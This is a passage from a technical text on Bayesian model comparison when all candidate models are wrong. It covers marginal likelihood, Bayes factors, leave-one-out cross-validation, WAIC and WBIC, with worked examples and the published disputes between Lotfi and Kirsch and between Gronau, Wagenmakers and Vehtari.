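Fong and Holmes also give a theoretical reason to use the marginal likelihood. They start from the loss-based updating of Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, in which the posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(−w × loss), and w sets how much weight the data get. To score a forecast, they apply a function g to the loss of each parameter value at the new observation, average the result over the current posterior and take the logarithm. They call g coherent if the scores of successive observations always add up to the score of the whole data set scored at once, so that the total does not depend on the order or grouping of the data.

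They prove that the only continuous, decreasing and coherent g is exp(−w × loss). In ordinary Bayesian updating, w is 1 and the loss is minus the log likelihood, so the total score is the log marginal likelihood.

The proof starts with a prior that puts all its probability on one parameter value. Coherence then requires g(a) g(b) = g(a + b) for any two losses a and b, so g must have the form exp(−λ × loss). If the prior is instead divided between two parameter values, the first observation shifts probability from one to the other by an amount that depends on w. The scores then add up correctly only if λ = w or λ = 0, and λ = 0 would give every forecast the same score.

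The proof does not assume that the model is true, so the theorem also applies to misspecified models. But it covers only running totals that start from the prior, so it does not rule out LOO, which is not a running total but also gives the same result for any order of exchangeable data. Coherence also does not imply that the model with the higher total will predict the next observation better. Fong and Holmes themselves recommend dropping the early forecasts, which gives up full coherence and keeps only the weaker property that reordering the data within the training set or within the test set does not change the result.

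### A good record and a poor current forecast

The log marginal likelihood adds up a model's scores over all the data, so a model can stay ahead after it has stopped being the better forecaster. Suppose the straight line scores 5 more than the storm curve over the first ten storms, because the curve's exponent is still very uncertain. From the eleventh storm on, the curve forecasts better and scores 0.05 more per storm, but the Bayes factor favours the line until the 110th.

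Lotfi and colleagues constructed a case like this by generating 100 observations from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, in which the higher frequencies tended to have smaller coefficients. They then compared a model with nine frequencies to one with only three, giving every coefficient the same standard normal prior. The nine-frequency model included the true function and fitted the curve much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the three-frequency model. The Bayes factor therefore favoured the three-frequency model, which predicted worse, by more than 10 billion to 1.

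Plotting the forecasts one by one showed why. The smaller model predicted better at first, and the larger one overtook it after about 50 observations. But the larger model did not make up its early losses until observation 297, so the Bayes factor selected the worse forecaster at every sample size from about 50 to 296. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the larger model a prior that favored smaller coefficients at higher frequencies, it predicted well from the start. The prior had therefore caused the problem, as in the polynomial example, but here it was an ordinary default rather than an extremely wide one.

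They proposed the conditional marginal likelihood as a criterion, which leaves out the early terms. When they conditioned on about 85 observations, the nine-frequency model scored 28.9 and the three-frequency model scored 11.45. Fong and Holmes had already proposed the same score, apart from the choice of how many terms to leave out.

Lotfi and colleagues also compared 25 neural networks for classifying images. With a narrow prior on the weights, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to have higher test accuracy. As they widened the prior, the correlation became negative, although the accuracies hardly changed. This evidence is weaker than the wave example because nobody can compute the marginal likelihood of such networks exactly. Lotfi and colleagues used an approximation that treats the posterior as a single normal peak, which they say penalises wide priors and large networks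 too heavily.

Andreas Kirsch's reply in ICLR Blogposts, *On Bayesian Model Selection*, agreed that the marginal likelihood is rarely the right way to select a model that will receive no further data, but argued that the conditional marginal likelihood is also unreliable. When models are misspecified and their priors also fit the data badly, their learning curves (expected score against sample size) can cross several times, and the best choice changes with the amount of data. In his simulated regression with 64 inputs and three misspecified models, the marginal likelihood did not identify the model that predicted best. The conditional version, which used half of the data for training, identified it only after four fifths of the observations had arrived.

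Kirsch also found that the first version of the neural-network comparison had computed an ordinary validation score instead of the conditional marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues corrected the error and replied that it affected one panel of one figure and that the corrected result was qualitatively the same. They said that most of their experiments, including the one with waves, used exact calculations, and that they had not meant the conditional version to replace cross-validation. The error therefore does not weaken the case against the full marginal likelihood, but whether the conditional version has any advantage over cross-validation is still disputed.

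### Drift, noise and penalty

With more data, the early forecasts make up a smaller share of the total. To see what takes over, let D₁ and D₂ be the KL divergences of two models from the source, each at its nearest parameter values, and let k₁ and k₂ be their numbers of parameters. For independent observations and regular models, the log Bayes factor in favour of model 1 is approximately

log BF₁₂ ≈ n (D₂ − D₁) + √n σ Z − ½ (k₁ − k₂) log n

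Here σ is the standard deviation, across observations, of the difference between the models' log scores at their nearest parameter values, and Z is approximately standard normal. The approximation leaves out a remainder that stays bounded as n grows and includes the effect of the prior's width.

The derivation starts from an identity that *Bayes factor consistency* (2016) uses to study the same question. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives, for any parameter value θ,

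log p(y | M) = log p(y | θ, M) + log p(θ | M) − log p(θ | y, M)

We can check this with the ten tosses that gave seven heads. At θ = 0.7, the log likelihood is −6.11, the log of the uniform prior density is 0, and the log of the posterior density is 1.08. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives −7.19, the log marginal likelihood found earlier.

When θ is the maximum likelihood estimate, the last term gives the BIC penalty of ½ k log n, because the posterior's peak rises as the posterior narrows. Replacing the estimate with the nearest parameter value changes the log likelihood only by a bounded amount. The difference between the two models' log likelihoods is then a sum of n independent differences in log score, each with mean D₂ − D₁ and standard deviation σ, so the central limit theorem gives the first two terms of the formula.

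None of these steps needs a true model, but they do need conditions. *Model Selection Principles in Misspecified Models* (2010) sets out some of them, including that the prior density must be bounded and must stay away from zero around the nearest parameter value. If the prior rules that value out, the posterior will not concentrate there, however much data there is. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen have shown that Bayesian inference can be inconsistent for misspecified linear models, so analysts cannot simply assume that such conditions hold.

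If D₁ is smaller than D₂, the first term eventually exceeds the other two, because n grows faster than √n or log n. The Bayes factor in favour of model 1 then grows exponentially with n. *A Short Note on Almost Sure Convergence of Bayes Factors* (2017) proves this in a more general setting, which includes countably infinite lists of models if some model on the list attains the smallest average divergence. With enough data, the Bayes factor therefore favours the nearest model, which is the second requirement for comparing wrong models, and the penalty is too small to change this. *Chernoff Index for Cox Test of Separate Parametric Families* (2016) likewise separates the log Bayes factor into a log likelihood ratio of order n and a correction of order log n, which does not affect the exponential rate.

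The penalty matters most when two models make identical predictions at their nearest parameter values, because the drift and the noise are then both zero. For instance, if the storm curve's nearest exponent were exactly 1, the curve and the straight line would be equally near to the truth, and the ½ log n penalty would eventually favour the line. But if two models are equally near and make different predictions, the noise grows like √n and soon outweighs any difference in complexity.

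### Three kinds of tie

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, worked out how posterior model probabilities behave when two models are equally close to the source. They were motivated by a problem in biology: Bayesian analyses of evolutionary trees often give one tree a probability of almost 100%, even when different analyses of the same species support different trees. They distinguish three types of behavior in large samples.

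In the type they call good, the posterior probability converges to one sensible value. This happens when the models are identical or overlap around the nearest parameter value. Suppose a coin is fair, one model has a uniform prior on chances of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and the other has one between 0 and 1. The first model's prior density is five times as high at 0.5, so its posterior probability tends to 5/6.

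In the bad type, the posterior probability keeps varying from one data set to the next, however large the data sets are. This happens when the models do not overlap but become indistinguishable at the parameter values nearest the truth. Yang and Zhu's example is an accurate balance whose errors have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under one model the balance reads too low on average, and under the other it reads too high. In both models the value nearest the truth is a bias of zero. If both also have the right standard deviation, the posterior probability of either model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If they instead assume a standard deviation of 1/3, the probabilities concentrate near 0 and 1, and about 44% of large data sets give one model or the other a probability above 99%. Overstating the precision of the measurements makes the probabilities more extreme without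 making them any better. The harm is limited, because the posterior distribution of the bias would be concentrated near zero under either model.

The ugly type occurs when the models are equally wrong and make different predictions even at the parameter values that bring each closest to the truth. In half of all large data sets, the posterior probability of the first model is close to 1, and in the other half it is close to 0.

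The earlier example of a fair coin with candidates 0.4 and 0.6 is of this type. The posterior probability stays between 0.01 and 0.99 only if the number of heads is within five of half the tosses. This happens in 27% of data sets with 1,000 tosses, 8.8% with 10,000 and 0.9% with a million. More data therefore make a posterior probability near 0 or 1 more likely, although they contain no information in favour of either candidate.

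The same thing happens when the models have free parameters. Yang and Zhu repeated the exercise with normal data of variance 1 and two models that estimate the mean but fix the variance, one at 4 and the other at about 0.39. The two models are equally far from the truth in KL divergence, and the posterior probability of each again tends to 0 in half of the data sets and to 1 in the other half.

### Near-ties

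Two real models are unlikely to be exactly equally wrong. Yang and Zhu therefore also compared the candidates 0.42 and 0.6 for the fair coin. Here 0.42 is nearer to the truth and must win in the end. But with 1,000 tosses, 0.6 received a posterior probability above 99% in 14.8% of data sets. The formula for drift and noise accounts for this. The gap in KL divergence is 0.0074 per toss and σ is 0.364, which gives:

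| Tosses | Drift in favour of 0.42 | Standard deviation of the noise | Data sets that give 0.6 more than 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 14.8% |
| 10,000 | 74 | 36 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 744 | 115 | almost none |

Strong support for the worse candidate is more common with 1,000 tosses than with 100. With few tosses, the noise is seldom large enough to produce extreme odds. With very many, the drift outweighs the noise. In between, the noise is large enough to produce extreme odds, and the drift is still too small to determine which candidate they favor. Yang and Zhu found that 0.6 receives more than 99% of the posterior probability in over 1% of data sets at every sample size from 36 to 11,611.

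How long this lasts depends on how much the models' predictions differ, as well as on the gap in KL divergence. Suppose the candidates are 0.4 and 0.42, again for a fair coin. The gap is the same as before, because 0.4 and 0.6 are equally far from 0.5, but the two candidates now make similar predictions for every toss, so σ is only 0.041. After 1,000 tosses the drift is still 7.4, while the standard deviation of the noise is 1.3, and the worse candidate almost never wins. The trouble arises when models are about equally good but make different predictions. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) derives a variance formula for linear regression in which such differences also increase the noise.

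In *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, Huggins and Miller (2020) turned this into a general theorem about near-ties. They let the gap between two models shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so that the ratio of drift to noise stays fixed at η as the data grow. The posterior probability of the nearer model then tends to 1 with probability Φ(η) and to 0 otherwise, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the drift equals one standard deviation of the noise, the nearer model is favored with near certainty in 84% of data sets, and the other model is favored with near certainty in the remaining 16%. If the models tie exactly, η = 0 and each has a 50% chance of being favored. To remedy this, they average the posterior probabilities over many resampled versions of the data.

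Near-ties are plausible in practice. An evolutionary tree predicts DNA sequences only when combined with a model of how DNA changes, and that model is always simplified. Yang and Zhu simulated sequences from a known tree with one very short branch and let the rate of change vary along the sequence. They then analysed the sequences with a model that assumes a constant rate, so every candidate was wrong, but the one with the true tree was the least wrong. With sequences of 10,000 positions and a threshold of 1%, they rejected the true tree in 25.0% of data sets and accepted a wrong one in 16.6%.

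One suggested remedy is to add the missing possibility to the list, such as a tree in which several branches split at the same point, or a candidate of 0.5 for the coin. This works if the analyst knows what is missing. Yang and Zhu note that trees of this kind may be biologically implausible, and that the results depend heavily on the prior when they are included.

### The same data under LOO

Cross-validation is subject to the same noise as the Bayes factor. Suppose a fair coin gives 480 heads in 1,000 tosses, and two candidate models fix the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. Neither model has free parameters, so leaving out a toss does not change its forecasts, and the leave-one-out (LOO) difference equals the log Bayes factor. Each of the 520 tails adds log 1.5 = 0.405 in favour of 0.4, and each of the 480 heads adds the same amount in favour of 0.6. Both criteria therefore favour 0.4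 by 40 × 0.405 = 16.2.

The difference lies in how analysts usually interpret that number. With equal prior odds, the Bayes factor turns it into posterior odds of about 11 million to 1. An analyst who uses LOO also computes its standard error:

- the average difference per toss is 16.2/1,000 = 0.0162
- the sum of squared deviations from it is 1,000 × (0.405² − 0.0162²) = 164.1
- the standard error is √(1,000/999 × 164.1) = 12.8

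The lead is only 1.3 standard errors. In the normal approximation, the probability that 0.4 predicts better is about 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Even that is too favourable to 0.4, since the two candidates predict a fair coin equally well. A fair coin produces a lead at least this large, in either direction, in about a fifth of all data sets.

The standard error is unusually reliable in this example because the candidates estimate nothing from the data, so the differences at separate tosses are independent. An analyst could also report it next to the log Bayes factor, which here equals the total difference in log score. The standard error measures how much that difference would vary in new data from the same source. The posterior odds instead measure how much more probable it is that one candidate produced these particular tosses than that the other did, given that one of them did. If the coin's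 chance of heads were certainly either 0.4 or 0.6, then odds of 11 million to 1 would be correct.

This makes it hard to defend posterior model probabilities by interpreting them more loosely. Mattei accepts that the true model is usually not on the list and proposes reading a posterior probability as the probability that a model is the most useful one available. For predicting a fair coin, heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 are equally useful, yet the odds are 11 million to 1. Mattei acknowledges that posterior probabilities can be overconfident, and warns that a value near one may only mean that a model is less useless than the others. Yang and Zhu mention the view that the user is at fault for not including the true model, but reply that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is undesirable in any method.

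Checking each model against the data separately would at least have exposed the problem. The candidate 0.4 predicts about 400 heads in 1,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of 15.5. The observed 480 is more than five standard deviations away, so the data contradict the winning model almost as clearly as the losing one.

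## Theorems about cross-validation and WAIC when every model is wrong

Unlike the Bayes factor, LOO and WAIC estimate only how well the fitted model will predict new data. They can do this even when no candidate model is true, because the observed data come from the true distribution.

### Observations as draws from the source

Elpd is an average over an unknown density p_t, but every observation is a draw from p_t. When the analyst fits the model without yᵢ, yᵢ can therefore serve as a new observation. If the observations are independent draws from one source, the average of LOO over data sets is exactly n times the average elpd of the model fitted to n − 1 observations. This result holds even if the model is false, and Watanabe points out that it holds for both regular and singular models.

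The smallest case, with two observations, confirms this. Suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only a 40% or a 60% chance of heads, with equal prior probability. After one head, the model gives another head a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. By symmetry, its elpd after any single toss is ½ log 0.52 + ½ log 0.48 = −0.694. With two tosses, LOO is 2 log 0.52 = −1.308 if they match and 2 log 0.48 = −1.468 if they differ. These outcomes are equally likely, so LOO averages −1.388, twice the elpd after one toss.

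The theorems assume that new observations come from the same source as the old ones and that the observations are exchangeable. Daily temperatures are not exchangeable, because the temperatures on either side of a missing day reveal most of what the missing value would be. Given the parameters, WAIC also scores each observation separately, which suits models that treat the observations as conditionally independent. *On WAIC for Dependent Data* (2026) proposes a covariance correction for other cases.

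For a normal model with one unknown mean, Gelman and colleagues find that fitting to n − 1 observations instead of n lowers total LOO by about 1/(2n). If each parameter lowers it by the same amount, total LOO for a model with ten parameters and 100 observations would be 0.05 lower.

### The penalty for a wrong model

AIC assumes that fitting inflates a model's score by the number of parameters. The inflation can differ from that number when the model is wrong, and a model with one parameter shows why.

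Let θ₀ be the nearest parameter value. Each observation has a slope, the derivative of log p(yᵢ | θ) at θ₀. The slopes average zero over the source because θ₀ maximises the expected log score. Let I be their variance, and let J be the curvature, meaning minus the average second derivative at θ₀. Then, in large samples:

1. The estimate θ̂ misses θ₀ by about δ = (sum of the slopes)/(nJ), and the variance of δ is I/(nJ²).
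2. On the data used for fitting, θ̂ is the best value and beats θ₀ by about ½nJδ².
3. On n new observations, θ₀ is the best value on average and beats θ̂ by about ½nJδ².
4. The inflation is the sum of the two, nJδ², and its average is nJ × I/(nJ²) = I/J.

With several parameters, I and J are matrices and the penalty becomes Takeuchi's, tr(J⁻¹I), the sum of the diagonal entries of J⁻¹I.

To see when it equals the parameter count, write p′ and p″ for the first two derivatives of the density with respect to θ. The second derivative of log p is p″/p − (p′/p)². Averaged over the source at θ₀, this gives

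J = I − E[p″/p]

If the model at θ₀ is the source, the last term is ∫ p″ dy, which is zero because the density integrates to one at every θ. Then J = I, and tr(J⁻¹I) is the number of parameters. If the model is wrong, the term can take either sign, and the equality holds only by coincidence.

The four steps concern a forecast from θ̂. *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (Watanabe, 2009) proves that the posterior predictive distribution needs the same correction in regular models that do not contain the distribution that generated the data. WAIC's penalty converges to this correction. The posterior variance of θ is about 1/(nJ), so the log likelihood of observation i has a variance of about (slopeᵢ)²/(nJ) across the posterior. Summing these variances over the n observations gives I/J without computing either matrix.

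WAIC's penalty still has sampling noise, even though it avoids the matrices. Watanabe also shows that it differs from the sample version of Takeuchi's penalty by an amount of order 1/n, while both vary around the correct value by an amount of order 1/√n.

### A model with the wrong variance

Suppose a model assumes normal measurements with variance 1 and estimates only their mean, with a flat prior, but the true variance is 4. The slope for an observation is y − θ₀, so I = 4, while J = 1. The correct penalty is 4, although the model has one parameter.

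Gelman and colleagues give formulas for each criterion in this model and evaluate them for a true variance of 1. Putting in a true variance of 4 and 100 observations gives these averages over data sets:

| Criterion | Score on the fitted data | Penalty | Result | Quantity it should estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC and DIC | −289.89 | 1 | −290.89 | −293.89 |
| WAIC | −288.43 | 3.97 | −292.40 | −292.39 |
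| LOO | −288.43 | 3.97 (implied) | −292.40 | −292.39 |

LOO has no explicit penalty, so the table shows how far it falls below the score on the fitted data. AIC and DIC overstate the model's performance by 3. DIC's penalty is exactly 1 for any data because it depends on the width of the posterior, which comes from the assumed variance.

Mervyn Stone proved in 1977 that LOO with maximum likelihood estimates is equivalent to AIC in large samples. The example shows that the equivalence holds only if the model is right, or at least has I = J.

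The last column also shows a benefit of averaging over the posterior. With its mean set to the true value, the model would score −291.89 on 100 new observations. The posterior predictive distribution falls short of that by 0.5, and the plug-in forecast by 2. If the true variance were 1, both would fall short by about 0.5.

### Why WAIC and LOO agree

Taking yᵢ out of the data amounts to dividing the posterior by p(yᵢ | θ) and rescaling. The LOO forecast is therefore

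p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ) = 1 / E_post[ 1/p(yᵢ | θ) ]

As θ varies over the posterior, log p(yᵢ | θ) has a mean m, a variance v, and third and fourth cumulants c₃ and c₄, which measure its skewness and the weight of its tails. Expanding each criterion's term for yᵢ gives

LOO term = m − v/2 + c₃/6 − c₄/24 + …

WAIC term = m − v/2 + c₃/6 + c₄/24 + …

WAIC and LOO first differ in the fourth-cumulant term, by c₄/12. For the ten coin tosses with seven heads, c₄/12 summed over the observations is 0.0129, and the actual gap is 0.0132. The three tails, which the model predicts less well, account for 85% of the sum.

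Watanabe's 2010 theorem turns this expansion into a proof. The difference is of order 1/n² per observation, or 1/n in total, and this holds for the two values computed on the same data, not just for their averages. The theorem assumes independent observations from one source and adds four conditions:

- The parameter space is closed and bounded, with a boundary defined by analytic functions (smooth functions that equal their own power series).
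- The prior is smooth and is the product of an analytic function and a strictly positive one.
- The log density is an analytic function of the parameters, and its differences from the nearest distribution have finite moments up to at least the eighth.
- Close to the nearest parameter values, the average loss in log score is at least a fixed multiple of the average squared difference in log density.

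*Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) calls the last condition "relatively finite variance". It holds if the model is regular or contains the source, but may fail if the model is both singular and wrong.

In a singular model, the nearest parameter values can form a curve or a surface instead of a single point. The expected shortfall per new observation, relative to the nearest distribution, is then λ/n instead of k/(2n). The number λ, called the real log canonical threshold, depends on the geometry of that set and on the prior.

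Watanabe illustrated this with a neural network that had three hidden units and 18 parameters, fitted to 200 observations from a network with one hidden unit. Over 100 data sets, the shortfall averaged 0.0264. The WAIC estimate averaged 0.0278 and the LOO estimate 0.0298, and the correlation between the two was 0.996. One version of DIC, which uses the posterior mean of the weights, averaged −35.1. Very different weights can produce the same network function, and averaging them can give a network that fits badly. The fitted model could represent the network that generated the data, so the experiment tests the theory for singular models but not for wrong ones.

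### Where the theory and the approximation fail

Watanabe (2009) described the relation behind WAIC as applying to any true distribution. *Asymptotic Learning Curve and Renormalizable Condition in Statistical Learning Theory* (Watanabe, 2010) then gave an example that limits part of the theory. The data are pairs of independent standard normal values, centred on (0, 0). The model also has unit variances but centres the pairs on (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)), so no value of a matches the true distribution.

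The KL divergence is (a⁴ + 1)/2, which is smallest at a = 0 and almost flat around it. But the predictions for the first value change in direct proportion to a. The data therefore determine the parameter a poorly, while the log likelihoods still vary a great deal across the posterior. WAIC's penalty grows like n^(1/3) instead of settling at a constant, so a thousand times as much data makes it ten times as large. WAIC still estimates the expected loss in this example, but the proof guarantees only that the error per observation is of smaller order than n^(−2/3), instead of smaller order than 1/n.

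Influential observations are a more common problem. According to *Bayesian measures of leverage and influence* (2025), WAIC's penalty is a sum of the observations' local influences. If one observation largely determines its own prediction, the higher cumulants are no longer negligible.

Linear regression with a flat prior and a known error variance of 1 shows the size of the effect. The leverage of an observation is the weight it has in its own fitted value. For an observation that lies 2 units from its fitted value, the terms are (leaving out a constant common to both):

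| Leverage | LOO term | WAIC term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.27 | −2.27 |
| 0.5 | −4.35 | −3.66 |
| 0.8 | −10.80 | −4.93 |

At a leverage of 0.8, including the observation moves the fitted value 80% of the way towards it, which reduces the prediction error from 10 to 2. LOO measures the larger error directly, while WAIC extrapolates from a posterior that has already used the observation.

With a flat prior, the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of observations, so small samples and weak priors make the problem worse. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) also warns that WAIC can severely underestimate its penalty in these conditions, and describes LOO as more robust.

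Gelman and colleagues identify a related difference between WAIC and LOO in hierarchical and flexible regression models. WAIC estimates how well the model will predict new outcomes at inputs, or in groups, that are already in the data. LOO predicts each outcome from the other observations, which amounts to predicting a new group if the outcome is the only one in its group.

### What WBIC estimates

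WBIC targets the marginal likelihood instead. Watanabe shows that minus the log marginal likelihood is approximately

−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | θ₀) + λ log n

A singular model's expected loss on n new observations therefore exceeds that of the nearest distribution by about λ, and its log marginal likelihood falls short of that distribution's by about λ log n, with the same λ in both. In the neural-network experiment, Watanabe estimated λ at 5.6, so λ log n is 29.7 for 200 observations. BIC would use half the parameter count, 9, in place of λ and subtract 47.7.

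For regular models, WBIC agrees with BIC in large samples even if the model is wrong. Misspecification therefore leaves the leading penalty in the marginal likelihood at ½k log n, but it changes the WAIC penalty from k to tr(J⁻¹I).

Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, relate the two criteria without assuming that any candidate model is true. On the scale of total loss, the expected WBIC exceeds the expected WAIC by λ(log n − 1), minus a term for the variation of the log likelihood across WBIC's modified posterior. An analyst who has computed that posterior can therefore use it to approximate WAIC. But the error bound for this approximation is of order √(log n), which grows slowly with the sample size. Model comparisons often depend on differences of a few units, so the approximation is not yet a safe substitute for computing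 WAIC directly.

### Finding the nearest model

Under the same conditions, LOO equals the log score of the nearest parameter value on the observed data plus a random remainder that does not grow with n. For two models that make different predictions, this gives

LOO₁ − LOO₂ ≈ n(D₂ − D₁) + √n σ Z + remainder

The first two terms are the same drift and noise as in the log Bayes factor. If model 1 is strictly nearer, the drift eventually dominates, so the probability that LOO selects model 1 tends to one. The same holds for WAIC because its difference from LOO vanishes.

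LOO therefore meets the requirement of finding the nearest model, but near-ties delay it about as much as they delay the Bayes factor.

### Nested models that tie

The criteria behave differently when one model contains another and the extra parameter is useless. Suppose the true mean of some normal measurements is zero. A small model fixes the mean at zero and a larger one estimates it with a flat prior, and both fix the variance at 1. Both contain the same nearest distribution, so the first two terms of the formula vanish and only the remainder is left. From the LOO formula for this model, the larger model's lead is approximately

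½(nȳ² − s² − 1)

where ȳ is the sample mean and s² the sample variance. Since ȳ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the quantity nȳ² has the same distribution at every sample size. The chance that LOO prefers the larger model therefore never falls to zero. AIC prefers the larger model if nȳ² exceeds 2, and BIC does so if it exceeds log n. In large samples, the chances of choosing the larger model are:

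| Criterion | True variance | 100 observations | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO and WAIC | 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| AIC | 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| BIC | 1 | 3% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| LOO and WAIC | 4 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| AIC | 4 | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| BIC | 4 | 28% | 13% | 6% |

BIC is consistent in both cases, but with the wrong variance it does no better than LOO at 100 observations and still errs in 6% of data sets with a million observations. AIC chooses almost at random because its penalty is a quarter of what it should be.

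Jun Shao proved in 1993 that, in linear regression, the probability that leave-one-out cross-validation selects the smallest correct model does not tend to one as the sample grows. Shao also showed that cross-validation becomes consistent if the share of the data left out tends to 100% while the training set still grows. Useless parameters increase forecast error more when the model is fitted to so little of the data.

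This matters a great deal if the question is whether the mean is exactly zero. More data should settle that question, but LOO never settles it, however large the sample. Quentin Gronau and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers criticise LOO partly for this reason.

The mistake has little effect on prediction. With a true variance of 1, when LOO wrongly chooses the larger model, that model's total log score over n new observations is on average 1.8 lower than the smaller model's. At n = 10,000, this is 0.00018 per observation. The opposite mistake can harm prediction more. If the true mean is 0.03, again with 10,000 observations, BIC sets the mean to zero in 51% of data sets and LOO in only 6%. Compared with using the true mean, setting it to zero lowers the total log score over the next 10,000 observations by 4.5 on average, while estimating it lowers the score by 0.5.

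The figure of 1.8 is well above that average of 0.5 because LOO tends to favour the larger model in the data sets where that model predicts worst. If the sample mean is far from zero, nȳ² is large, and LOO gives the larger model a bigger lead even though its estimate of the mean is further from the truth. Watanabe proved more generally that a model's actual shortfall and its LOO shortfall, both measured relative to the nearest distribution, add up to approximately the constant 2λ/n. In the neural-network experiment, the two shortfalls had a correlation of −0.85 across data sets. LOO can therefore be almost unbiased on average and still err in the wrong direction on a particular data set.

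### Cross-validation as an approximate Bayes decision

In Bayesian decision theory, an analyst chooses the action with the smallest posterior expected loss. Bernardo and Smith conjectured that cross-validation approximates this loss. Le and Clarke proved that the difference between the posterior expected loss and the average leave-one-out loss tends to zero as data accumulate. Their proof covers squared error, absolute error and the log score, for both Bayes and plug-in predictors. For squared error, the conditions include finite moments of order slightly above four and densities that vary continuously with the inputs. Choosing a model or a set of weights by cross-validation is then approximately a Bayes decision.

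They proved this only for M-complete problems, because the convergence has no definition in their strict M-open case.

The theorem gives weaker support for using LOO on wrong models than it may appear to. Le and Clarke compute the posterior expected loss from a predictive distribution that averages over the candidates, so the result depends on that distribution describing the data. For the model with the wrong variance, for example, the predictive distribution implies an expected squared error of about 1, but the leave-one-out average is about 4, and more data do not close the gap. Both losses lead to the same forecast, the sample mean, but only the leave-one-out average correctly estimates the size of its errors.

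## Cases worked out by hand: the dispute over leave-one-out

Shao showed in 1993 that leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) need not settle on the smallest correct model, and this result became the subject of a public dispute in 2018. In *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018) worked out three examples in which the data agree perfectly with a simple model, yet LOO gives it only modest support. Their critics answered that the examples misuse LOO and assume that one of the candidate models is true. Much of the disagreement was about whether the analyst wants to judge a hypothesis or to predict.

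### A law that every observation confirms

Suppose every swan observed so far has been white, and we want to know whether all swans are white. One model, the law, fixes the chance θ of a white swan at 1. In the other model, θ is unknown and has a Beta(a, b) prior, with density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, which is uniform when a = b = 1.

The law gives every white swan probability 1, so its LOO is zero. After n − 1 white swans, the rival gives the next one a probability of (a + n − 1)/(a + n − 1 + b). The law's lead over n swans is therefore

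lead = n log[1 + b/(a + n − 1)]

For small x, log(1 + x) is close to x, so when n is large the lead is close to nb/(a + n − 1), which tends to b as n grows. The rival's disadvantage per swan shrinks like b/n, but LOO sums it over n swans, and the two effects cancel.

Gronau and Wagenmakers convert the lead into a weight, e^lead/(1 + e^lead). Under the uniform prior the weight can never exceed e/(1 + e) = 0.731. Under Jeffreys's prior, where a = b = 1/2, it behaves even more strangely:

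| White swans | LOO weight of the law, uniform prior | LOO weight, Jeffreys's prior | Bayes factor for the law, uniform prior | Bayes factor, Jeffreys's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.625 | 11 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.730 | 0.623 | 101 | 17.7 |
| Limit | 0.731 | 0.622 | infinite | infinite |

With Jeffreys's prior, each additional white swan lowers the law's weight. The swan agrees with the law, but it also moves the rival's posterior towards 1, and the resulting improvement in the rival's predictions has the larger effect.

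The Bayes factor grows without limit because it includes the early forecasts. Under the uniform prior, the law's advantage at the kth swan is log[(k + 1)/k]. The log Bayes factor is the sum of these advantages over all n swans, which equals log(n + 1). LOO uses only the last swan's advantage, multiplied by n.

Gronau and Wagenmakers also object that LOO depends on the prior even as the number of observations, n, goes to infinity. They are right, but this is no reason to prefer the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor grows like nᵇ, where b is the same prior parameter that LOO depends on, so it depends on b more and more as data accumulate.

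### A fair coin and a mean of zero

In the chance example, the simple model fixes a coin's chance of heads at 1/2, the rival gives it a beta prior, and exactly half of the tosses are heads. The simple model's lead tends to 1 for any beta prior, so its weight again tends to 0.731. With a Beta(1, 5) prior, the weight rises above that value and then falls back toward it. Under a uniform prior, the Bayes factor for the simple model is 2.7 after 10 tosses and 8.0 after 100, and it grows roughly as the square root of the number of tosses.

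The zero-mean example compares a normal model with mean zero to one that estimates the mean, using data whose sample mean is exactly 0 and sample variance exactly 1. The zero-mean model's lead in leave-one-out log score again tends to 1 as n grows. If the second model's prior for the mean is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the Bayes factor in favor of the zero-mean model is √(n + 1), or about 10 after 100 observations.

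### The reply

Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) object in *Limitations of “Limitations of Bayesian Leave-one-out Cross-Validation for Model Selection”* that all the examples are M-closed, whereas cross-validation is usually recommended for M-open problems. The examples are M-closed, but they are still relevant to M-open problems. LOO's support is limited because the two models make the same predictions at their nearest parameter values, and false models can do that too.

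The objection to the weights is stronger. Gronau and Wagenmakers convert the LOO difference directly into a weight, which the papers they cite for LOO do not recommend. One recommended alternative accounts for the standard error of the difference, but it would change nothing in the swan example, because the difference is the same for every swan and the standard error is therefore zero.

The other alternative is stacking, which weights the models so that their mixture has the best LOO score. The law gives each left-out swan probability 1 and the rival gives it some probability c below 1, so a mixture with weight w on the law gives it w + (1 − w)c, which is largest at w = 1. Stacking therefore puts all the weight on the law, whatever the prior and however few the swans. It also puts all the weight on the simple model in the chance example.

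Stacking does not find the true model in general, and Vehtari and colleagues do not claim that it does. Suppose the measurements in the zero-mean example are random draws with a true mean of zero, instead of averaging exactly zero. In large samples, stacking then gives the larger model some weight whenever the sample mean is more than one standard error from zero, which happens in about 32% of data sets, however large they are.

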